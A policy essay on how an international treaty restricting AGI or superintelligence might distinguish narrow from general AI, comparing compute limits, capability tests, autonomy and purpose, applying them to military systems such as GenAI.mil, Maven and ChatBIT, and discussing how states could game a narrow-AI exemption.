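The exemption for scientific discovery names a single purpose, but a system built for that purpose could have very broad abilities, such as doing original work in chemistry, economics and computer science. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a post by the blogger tsvibt, argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to cover a "generalist scientist tool-AI", even though its makers could plausibly deny that they were building AGI. Under Article VIII, the dispute would be over whether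 research on such a system advances general cognitive capabilities, a phrase that the draft does not define and the technical body would have to interpret.

tsvibt also considers making it illegal to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions building AGI. Courts already judge intentions, for example when they decide whether a killing was murder, and even a ban that people could evade might put off researchers who want to publish their work. That seems plausible inside one country. Between two rival governments it is much weaker, because a government that wants a general system can write the job descriptions itself.

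### Variety of tasks

The number and variety of tasks a system can perform is the criterion closest to the ordinary meaning of "general". The EU's AI Act uses this criterion. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products, but it doesn't specify how many tasks the model must perform.

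*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a similar test. It defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and is not confined to a specific domain. The draft treaty would ban such systems for both civilian and military use. The EU definition requires only competence, so a mediocre chatbot could count as general-purpose in the EU without counting as AGI under Miotti's treaty.

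Counting tasks is hard because people can divide the same work in different ways. A program that plays chess, Go and shogi performs three tasks, or only one if playing board games counts as a single task. Translating Korean into English is one task, but a translator who handles patents, poems and medical records needs to know something about each. A developer who wanted its system classified as narrow would describe the work in a few broad categories, while a suspicious rival would split it into hundreds of tasks.

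In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by fixing the list in advance. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it by scoring ten broad, equally weighted abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence.

A fixed list gives both sides the same tasks to argue about, but a single total score can hide large differences between models. A model that scores 100 per cent on seven abilities and zero on three gets a total of 70 per cent, and so does a model that scores 70 per cent on all ten. Negotiators would have to decide whether to restrict both. They would also have to choose a threshold knowing which existing models it would cover, just as negotiators setting a range limit for the Backfire would have known which existing aircraft it would cover.

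Inspectors can properly measure the variety of tasks a model can do only after it has been trained. Before then, they have to rely on the developer's forecast, and developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

### Training data

Training data can help show whether a model is narrow or general. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot draft a contract, whatever its size. Inspectors could in principle check the data before training begins, without needing to run the model.

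Neither Scher's draft nor Miotti's uses data to separate narrow from general AI. Scher's draft does require states to submit all the training data and code for medium-sized runs, but mainly so that inspectors can see what is being trained and how. The EU definition mentions large amounts of data as a typical feature of general-purpose models but does not require it.

Training data is probably most useful for separating narrow from general AI at the extremes. A model trained on temperature and pressure readings will predict the weather and do little else, while one trained on most of the public internet will be broad. In between, specialised collections often contain more than their labels suggest. A collection of computer code includes comments, manuals and arguments between programmers, all in ordinary language, and the programs deal with banking, genetics and hundreds of other subjects.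 A model trained on it may learn a good deal about those subjects too. Any classification based on training data also holds only until somebody trains the model on something else.

### Banning an outcome

Some proposals define the forbidden system by what it could do to the world rather than by its breadth. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition makes clear what the drafters fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Whether it does would also depend on things outside the model, such as how well people had secured their laboratories and power grids.

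Hernandez, a lawyer, objects to definitions of this type because a law has to apply before the harm occurs. If a rule forbids only whatever leads to extinction, nobody can show that a system falls under it until extinction has happened, and by then nobody can enforce it. She points out that other laws apply earlier. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data, and an American exporter who ships restricted software without a licence commits an offence regardless of intent.

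She was partly answering tsvibt, who had asked whether a fuzzy definition would matter, given that courts work with fuzzy concepts all the time. She replies that society can survive a court's mistake about murder and manslaughter but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, under which companies mostly face fines and may still develop a prohibited system internally. She says big companies already treat tax law this way, legally avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to achieve.

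The objection defeats an outcome definition that stands alone, but Scher and colleagues attach a presumption clause to theirs. If a developer breaks the draft's limits on training without the technical body's authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. The parties only have to establish the size of the training run and whether it was authorised, which they can do while the run is still under way. They don't have to prove what the finished model could do or what the developer intended.

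The 1997 agreements on missile defence used a similar rule in the opposite direction, deeming an interceptor harmless to strategic missiles if it stayed within certain limits in tests. Both rules replace an argument about what a system can really do with a fact that is easier to check, but how well they work depends on the limits they use.

The presumption applies only to developers who exceed the limits. If somebody managed to train a dangerous system below them, the other parties would still have to argue that the system met the outcome definition, or that its development "materially" advanced towards superintelligence, which Article I also forbids. The draft does not say whether a state accused of training a model over the limits may rebut the presumption by showing that it was, for example, only a weather model.

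### Training compute

The limits behind the presumption are amounts of training compute. Scher and colleagues divide new training runs into three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states must not train a model or let anyone in their territory do so.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

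A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. Without it, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would still allow people to use those models.

A developer can estimate the compute before training. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words the model learns from). A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 5.5 trillion tokens would need about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ceiling, so it would need approval but would not be banned. With 5.6 trillion tokens, it would slightly exceed the ceiling.

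Inspectors can also check compute without understanding the model, because large runs need many specialised chips. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, a cluster of this size, which could remain undeclared, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24.

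The drafters would have preferred to limit capability. They chose compute because it is relatively easy to define and measure, while nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They also want to stop developers from training dangerous models, because once one exists, governments would also have to control how people run it. That is harder to monitor and requires more intrusive inspections.

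The reasons for setting numerical limits are stronger than the reasons for these particular numbers. The paper calls its figures guesses and admits that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. It sets the ceiling a little below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Better training methods would also make the ceiling less effective. Researchers estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years and 10^22 in a little more than four, at which point a developer could train it without seeking permission. For this reason the draft also bans research that makes training general systems much more efficient. It lets the director-general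 change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it.

In 2023, Miotti had already proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. He called the thresholds imperfect proxies and wanted governments to review them in Geneva at least once a year. His ceiling covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have made GPT-4 illegal. That alone would probably have made it much harder to win support for than a ban on new training.

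The two ceilings use the same number but count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which are more precise than the 16-bit or shorter operations that developers mostly use for training. Read literally, his definition might leave out nearly all of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations stays under Miotti's ceiling but exceeds theirs. SALT's negotiators had the same problem with the range of a cruise missile, which depended on whether they measured the flight path or the distance to the target.

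The larger problem is that compute measures the amount of computation used in training, not how general the resulting system is. A developer could use a very large training run to build a system that only forecasts rain. The draft handles such cases by exempting self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses. Officials could use the compute limit to identify which runs to examine, but they would decide which of those were harmless largely by asking what each system was for. For the largest runs, the line between narrow and general AI would therefore still depend on the system's purpose.

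### Measured capability

Hernandez worries that policymakers will settle for a limit on compute because compute is easiest to measure, and that companies will then build whatever the limit fails to cover. She would instead define the dangerous capabilities. Her examples, meant only as illustrations, are an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale, and to deceive people systematically.

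She takes her model from nuclear agreements, which set thresholds for the precursors of a catastrophe so that they can be applied before one happens. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, and they single out missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

But an amount of plutonium is an input to a weapon, which makes it more like training compute than like a talent for deception, so her best examples partly support the approach she criticises. Her criticism still has force, because the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

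A capability threshold also applies late in development, because someone has to train all or most of a model before anyone can test it. The threshold can still apply before the model harms anyone, which answers her own objection to outcome definitions, but Scher and colleagues think that is too late for the most dangerous systems. They do use capability as a secondary check. During an approved run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if they show worrying abilities.

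Governments may find it easier to cooperate on tests than on limits. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would not commit either country to withhold a model that did badly, but they could give negotiators an agreed way of making the measurement, which the Backfire analysts lacked.

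Even with an agreed test, a developer who expected a bad result would have reasons to avoid or shape it, as missile designers had under SALT and the INF Treaty.

### Autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and reserves his strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system is autonomous to the extent that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing it. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent only within a narrow field.

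Requiring autonomy, generality and intelligence together protects many useful systems, but it also gives an owner three ways to argue that a system falls outside the definition. SALT II's drafters did the reverse with missiles, which counted as new if they differed from an old type in any one listed respect. An American negotiator who thought a Chinese model was dangerous would have to win the argument on all three criteria, while the Chinese side would have to win on only one.

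Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three to dispute, because it depends heavily on the software around a model. A language model that answers one question and stops is not very autonomous, but engineers can connect the same model to a program that feeds its answers back to it, gives it access to a computer and prompts it to continue until the job is done. tsvibt anticipates that developers will claim to be building something that is good only at thinking and bad at acting. That could be true of their product even if somebody else could turn the model inside it into an agent.

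For that reason, autonomy works better as a basis for rules about how models are used than as a way of classifying them. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen, for example, restricts what commanders do with a system without limiting what engineers can build.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five illustrative systems. All the compute figures except the frontier model's are assumptions. The compute column uses the limits in Scher's draft, and the capability column is based on whether tests would find human-level performance across many fields.

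| | Purpose | Variety of tasks | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 5 × 10^21, no approval needed | Narrow | Low |
| Game-playing system | Narrow | Narrow, unless each game counts | Narrow | 2 × 10^23, approval needed | Narrow | High, within the game |
| Very large weather model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 2 × 10^24, banned unless exempt | Narrow | Low |
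| Coding model | Narrow | Disputed | Broad | 8 × 10^23, approval needed | Disputed | Depends on the software around it |
| Current frontier model | General | General | Broad | Above 10^25, banned | General | Depends on the software around it |

The protein model would be easy to classify. The frontier model is almost as easy, since autonomy is the only criterion that leaves any doubt. If all AI systems resembled one of these two, negotiators could choose nearly any criterion and get the same result.

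The weather model is narrow by every measure except compute, but the draft's general rule would make it illegal. Article VIII encourages research on climate modelling, but that does not by itself raise the limit on the training run. The technical body would have to grant a separate exemption, which either Washington or Beijing could veto even if the veto harmed only farmers and pilots.

The game-playing system also looks narrow, although it acts without human help and might have learned several games by playing millions of matches against itself, which the draft counts as training. A poker program learns to bluff, so a test for systematic deception would need to distinguish bluffing at cards from lying to the program's operators.

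The coding model is the difficult case because its maker can honestly say it has one purpose, but programmers work in every industry. A model that can turn a bank's or a hospital's request into working software has to understand something about banks and hospitals. Miotti's treaty would ban the model if it reached human level on a wide enough variety of tasks, and the EU would call it general-purpose if it could competently do many distinct tasks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it meets either test.

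Under the compute limits, the coding model could go ahead with approval, while the much narrower weather model would need a special exemption. Negotiators could reduce this error by setting a lower threshold for models trained on language and code than for models trained on physical measurements. But the type of training data would then become part of the legal definition, and developers who mix the two types would have to argue about which limit applied.

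Breadth is also an imperfect guide to danger. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research, because they fear such systems would quickly produce superintelligence. A model that excels at programming but is poor at everything else might be closer to automating AI research than a chatbot that can discuss any subject at the level of a decent undergraduate. If this is the main danger, a treaty that permits coding models as narrow AI exempts one of the kinds of system that it is most important to control.

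### "Super intelligence"

The United States and China have begun to talk about these systems without settling what to call them. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump considers the new term more accurate because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he said all American documents would use it.

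Beijing's account was more guarded. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, its foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to anything, and it kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. It suggested that all parties discuss the matter further and seek consensus, which implies that they had not yet reached it.

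A government can respect another government's wording without accepting it. In 1972 the Soviets heard the American definition of a heavy missile, declined to adopt it and deployed the SS-19. China has less to gain from disagreeing over the White House's new term, because the term does not restrict anything. The White House's statement renamed the whole technology but did not separate powerful systems from weak ones, or general systems from narrow ones.

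Neither government appears to have published a definition since. After the November summit in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without discussing exactly what it meant. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA. She was reacting to an essay about machines far more capable than people, so she probably used the word much more narrowly than the administration does.

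The two sides can tolerate this confusion in a dialogue, since they can exchange testing methods without agreeing on a name. The planned channel for reporting "SI incidents" needs a firmer definition. If a Chinese weather model fails during a typhoon, or an American coding agent breaks into a company's network, officials in each capital will have to know whether they promised to report that kind of event.

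## Military models near the line

Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from identifying submarines by their sound to drafting campaign plans. A treaty that restricted general AI but permitted narrow AI would treat these tasks differently. Its drafters would first have to deal with a word that soldiers and AI researchers use differently.

### Two meanings of "multi-domain"

Officers call an operation multi-domain when it takes place in more than one of land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. AI researchers use the same word for a model that handles several subjects or tasks, such as law, medicine and programming, so a system can be broad in one sense and narrow in the other.

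Suppose a navy trains a model on radar signals, sonar recordings and satellite photographs. An officer would call the model multi-domain because its data come from ships, aircraft and orbit, but it only produces a list of vessels and their positions. It cannot write a letter or work out how much fuel a convoy needs. By contrast, an army chatbot might serve only soldiers on land, yet translate a prisoner's diary and debug a payroll program.

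| | One kind of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| One domain of warfare | Sonar program that identifies submarines | Chatbot for army staff |
| Several domains of warfare | Tracker that combines radar, sonar and satellite images | Planning assistant for a joint headquarters |

A treaty restricting "multi-domain AI" would cover the ship tracker but not the army's chatbot if the parties read the phrase in the military sense. In the rest of this section, "broad" and "narrow" refer to kinds of task.

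The ship tracker could also become broader if engineers connected it to a language model, so that sailors could ask which ships had left port since Tuesday and what they were likely to do next. The system could answer the first question from the tracker's records, but for the second it would need the language model's knowledge of naval habits and politics. The combined system would be about as general as the language model, even if the screen still showed a map of ships.

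### General models with military names

The clearest examples of general AI in military use are versions of commercial chatbots. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI site for its staff, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

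By June 2026, about 1.5 million of the Pentagon's more than 3 million personnel were using GenAI.mil, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). In September, a senior official said the site had seen more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. That covers most office work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that Northern Command, which defends North America, could use it to coordinate disaster relief, and that logisticians could use it to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requests. Grok for Government has a similar range of uses, from market research for equipment buyers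 to supply chain management. Its users can choose between faster and more deliberate modes and save "playbooks" for work they repeat.

Both products have a security accreditation called Impact Level 5, which lets staff enter sensitive but unclassified information. The accreditation does not limit what the model can do.

Neither ExecutiveGov nor The Ritz Herald names the model version behind either product or says whether the companies trained the models further on military material. If ChatGPT Mil is the ordinary model with stronger security, it is as general as the civilian product. Even if OpenAI did train it further, the company had good reason to keep the model's general abilities, because the Pentagon wants it to serve 3 million people with very different jobs.

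If these products run on leading commercial models, they would count as general on nearly every criterion in the proposals for an AI treaty. It is less clear whether they would count as autonomous, because that depends on the surrounding software, and neither account describes the tools acting without a user.

The Pentagon's only argument for calling these models narrow is their military purpose, and it is a weak argument. The American military runs hospitals, schools and courts as well as fleets, so a model that can help with all "military work" must cover medicine, teaching and law.

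Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer on calls to slow AI development: "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A treaty would bind both sides. But if it banned using general models as well as training them, as Miotti's draft does, the Pentagon would have to give up a tool that many of its staff use for paperwork.

### Targeting and planning systems

Other military systems are harder to classify because they combine narrow and general models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop programs that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Analysts used the results to decide where to look. Such a program is narrow by any ordinary test because it can only label objects in an image.

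The American software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which displays such detections on a map with other intelligence and helps staff choose and assign targets. When NATO acquired a version in 2025, it said the system would support AI applications including large language models. An inspector would call the program that finds trucks narrow, but would probably call a language model that summarises reports for the same officers general. The parties would have to decide whether the treaty applied to each model or to the whole system before they could classify Maven.

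Thunderforge is closer to general AI. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys commercial technology, announced that a team led by Scale AI would build it for planning and wargaming. Its first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The design combines language models, simulations and AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal. Scale promised human oversight, but that could mean an officer approves each step or only reads the finished plan.

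In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot that answered questions on military subjects. They built it by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper does not show that Chinese forces used ChatBIT in operations. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to take Llama back.

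ChatBIT would have been legal under a compute limit as strict as the one in Scher's draft. Meta trained its early models of ChatBIT's size on one to two trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the draft's threshold for a ban. If each military record contained 1,000 tokens, the further training took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original run or less. That was too little for the draft to regulate, even though it gave ChatBIT almost all of its military specialization. The model's breadth came almost entirely from Meta's training.

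The table gives a provisional classification for each system.

| | Kinds of task | Human role | What decides the result | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Project Maven programs | One | Analysts check what the program finds | It can only label objects | Narrow |
| Maven Smart System | Several | Staff choose the targets | Whether the language models inside it count | Disputed |
| Thunderforge | Many | Officers oversee the agents | A language model works with the other tools | Probably general |
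| ChatBIT | Many, at a modest level | Users ask questions | Its base model is broad but small | Disputed |
| ChatGPT Mil | Many | Staff use its drafts | A leading commercial model underneath | General |

### A general model with one job

Suppose an air force obtains a leading general model and trains it further on manuals, old orders and exercise records. It names the result Campaign Planner, instructs it to refuse questions about anything except campaign planning, and gives accounts only to planning staff. The air force could honestly say that the system has one purpose.

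Campaign Planner would still be general by capability. Further training mostly adds to what a model has already learned or changes how it responds. Training on 10,000 pages of air force manuals may make the model somewhat worse at unrelated work, but it will not erase its knowledge of chemistry or its ability to write software. Testers could confirm this by removing the instruction to refuse and asking the model to debug a program or explain how two drugs interact.

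The air force might reply that nobody will ask the model to do those things. That answer is reasonable if the treaty is meant to control how armed forces use AI, but poor if the parties fear what the model could do after somebody steals it or a new government changes its job. An administrator can add accounts and delete an instruction in minutes. If the air force had also trained the model to refuse, its engineers would have to train it further to reverse this, but that would take far less training than creating the model did.

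Under a limit on training compute, whether Campaign Planner is legal depends on the model the air force started with. Training a general model with 70 billion parameters on a further billion tokens of military documents would use about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than half of one per cent of the 10^23 FLOP that Scher's draft allows for further training of an existing model. Campaign Planner would therefore be legal if its base model already existed when the treaty took effect, because the draft lets people keep using such models. If the air force needed a new base model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, that training run would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body exempted it, whatever the finished product was called.

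The other side would therefore want to know where the base model came from and how much compute went into it, but the owner may not want to tell them. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the United States was leading by at least a year. A government that believes it has such a lead has little reason to let Chinese inspectors test a military model, even one it could truthfully describe as a planner.

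Campaign Planner has a narrow purpose but general capabilities, so a treaty has to state whether purpose or capability determines how a model is classified. For a treaty on dangerous models, capability is the safer test, because the owner can change a model's purpose without rebuilding it.

### Why planning favours breadth

The air force could avoid the problem by building a planner that really was narrow, using a new model trained only on planning data. This would be difficult because military planning uses a great deal of ordinary knowledge.

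When a headquarters wants to move a brigade across a river by Friday, the planner has to read orders, scouts' reports and perhaps messages from an ally in another language. The planner also needs to know the geography, including that the nearest bridge can bear only 40 tonnes, while the brigade's tanks weigh 60. Sending the tanks by a longer route takes more fuel, which puts more lorries on the same roads. The planner then has to predict how the enemy will respond to the lorries, which depends on the enemy's habits, fears and politics.

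Specialised programs can do some of this work, such as finding routes, calculating fuel and simulating the battle. But human staff still have to decide which program to run, give it the right inputs, notice if the simulation has left out the weak bridge, and explain the result to a general. An AI system that took over their job would need language skills and enough general knowledge to recognise a foolish answer.

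Whether this kind of system counts as narrow or general depends largely on the coordinator. The route finder and the fuel calculator are narrow, but the model that directs them is probably general. A treaty that classified each component separately would permit most of the planning system but restrict the coordinator, which makes the components work together.

Armed forces also have reasons to buy general models before they know what they will use them for. A headquarters might face a flood, a cyberattack and a refugee crisis within a year, and a single general model can help with all of them. The Ritz Herald reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his whole workforce that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day". That advice makes sense only for a general tool, because most of the workforce would have no use for a program that identifies submarines.

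Competition on speed adds to the pressure to automate. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Faster sensors help only until headquarters becomes the slowest step. After that, a commander who wants more speed has to automate some of the reading, comparing and drafting that staff officers do.

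### The case for small models

At the front, a small model on board a drone is often more practical than a large one in a distant data centre. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for the data centre to reply. If the enemy jams the radio link, no reply comes. A small image-recognition model on board can examine many frames a second without a link.

Hardware imposes a harder limit. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. A standard Nvidia H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory and can draw 700 watts. A model with 20 million parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs only 20 megabytes and can run on a cheap processor in a small drone.

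Specialised models are also easier to test. If a program has to label vehicles as tanks, lorries or buses, engineers can show it 10,000 pictures with known answers and count the mistakes. The error rate may not hold in fog or against good camouflage, but it is clear what counts as an error. Campaign plans are harder to judge, because experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan is good and the only full test may be a war.

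These are strong reasons to put small specialised models in missiles, drones and sonar buoys. They are much weaker for a headquarters, which has electricity, room for large computers and usually more time to decide. An army that could choose freely would probably want narrow models at the front and a general one at headquarters. A ban on general models would therefore do the most harm to its planning, intelligence analysis and administration.

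A small model can still be general. A language model with a few billion parameters can run on a good laptop and answer questions about cookery, contract law and artillery, though not always well. Narrow models can also be dangerous. A drone that recognises one kind of vehicle and attacks without human approval has almost no generality, but it can mistake a bus for a lorry and kill the passengers. A treaty that sorts models by breadth would not restrict that drone, so the parties would need a separate rule on how armed forces use AI.

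### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi appear to have discussed a rule of that kind in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The public knows of it mainly through Bessent, whom Mint describes as the lead American official on relations with China. He told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for AI). In the same sentence, he said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

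In a third version, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

These could be three attempts to describe the same idea, but they would have different effects as rules. The table shows how each one would apply to a system that acts with no human involvement.

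| | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI orders spare parts | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone selects and attacks one vehicle in a battle already under way | Prohibited | Depends on "major" | Probably allowed |
| AI adds targets to an air campaign that a general has approved | Prohibited | Probably prohibited | Probably allowed |
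| AI starts a war with a missile attack | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The first version is so broad that neither military is likely to follow it literally, since computers already make many minor decisions about stock and maintenance. The third covers only the start of an operation, so AI could perhaps direct much of the fighting once a person has launched it. The second falls between them, and a party could make it much broader or narrower by choosing what "major" means.

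None of the versions makes clear what a person must do to be "involved". The term covers both an officer who spends an hour questioning a proposed target and one who approves a new target every four seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Liao warned that unless it is clear which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

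In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports the same remark. The remark covers civilian as well as military AI, so it is broader than anything Bessent described, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi was urging this, and neither report indicates how Trump replied.

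An official joint text would settle some of this, but VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen on the same day. STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026) lists its four subjects as United Nations reform, energy supplies, international courts and preventing nuclear war. On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

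An earlier understanding between the two countries was narrower and better documented. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published a statement and that an official Chinese summary made the same point. That understanding had no means of verification either, but it named one decision that both governments could recognise, so it did not depend on a word like "major".

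The Shenzhen understanding concerns only use, so either country could train the largest general model it could afford and install it in every headquarters, as long as a person took part in the decisions. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. An AI treaty would probably exempt the model in a small drone that attacks without human approval, because the model is narrow, but a strict rule on military decisions would forbid the army to use the drone that way.

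## How a narrow-AI exemption could be gamed

A treaty that restricted general AI and exempted narrow AI would give each government a reason to get its own systems classed as narrow. Three premises support the prediction that governments would game the exemption:

- States want the capability that the treaty restricts.
- AI designs form a continuum, so some systems will fall close to any line.
- Rivals cannot cheaply see which side of the line a system is on.

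If all three are true, states should build up to the line and then argue about how to classify the results.

### Testing the premises

The United States and China both want capable AI. A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, a Chinese international relations scholar, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the summit will not change the US choice to compete strategically with China.

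But governments may not want everything that a treaty would restrict. If they came to believe, as MIRI does, that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would have little reason to game a ban on it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit far below superintelligence, at 10^24 FLOP, to leave a wide safety margin. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both chatbots are over the limit, and anyone can download them and use them for ordinary work. A wider safety margin restricts more systems that are useful, which gives states more reason to get around the limit.

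AI models vary continuously in size, since a developer can choose any amount of compute, but their breadth increases less smoothly. There is a gap between models trained on one kind of measurement and models trained on ordinary language, which learn about law, cookery and programming together. Negotiators could try to draw the line in that gap by treating every large model trained on ordinary language as general. That would restrict translation programs and coding tools that many governments would want to exempt, and each exemption would create new borderline cases.

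The premise that rivals cannot see what an AI system does is strong for secret military models but much weaker for models that a treaty opens to testing. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. An inspector who can use a model, however, needs only minutes to find out whether it translates Korean, whereas American analysts argued for years about the Backfire's range.

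Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a state wants the capability and also wants to stay within the treaty's wording. A state that does not care about the treaty can break it, and one that values the treaty may stay well clear of the line. When the Soviets signed SALT II, they had 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers, well below the limit of 820. The argument therefore supports a prediction about only some states and some systems. The moves those states might make fall into six kinds.

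### Designing just under a number

A designer who knows the limit can stop just short of it, as the US Army did with a missile built for a maximum range of 499 kilometres when the INF Treaty's ban began at 500. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory that had planned a run of 3 × 10^24 might cut it to 9.9 × 10^23 and look for ways to get more capability from each operation. The smaller run would be legal, but it would defeat the treaty's purpose only if the resulting model could do what the drafters feared.

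The best evidence for this move comes from American export rules for AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that crossed both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 crossed both, so the company made a version called the A800 that transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, said that the A800 "meets the US government’s clear test for reduced export control".

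Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia later modified its faster H100 to make the H800 for China. Because the rule covered only chips that crossed both the processing performance and transfer rate thresholds, Nvidia could keep the performance and cut only the transfer rate. Slower links between chips make it slower to train a large model, so the rule had some effect, though less than its drafters wanted.

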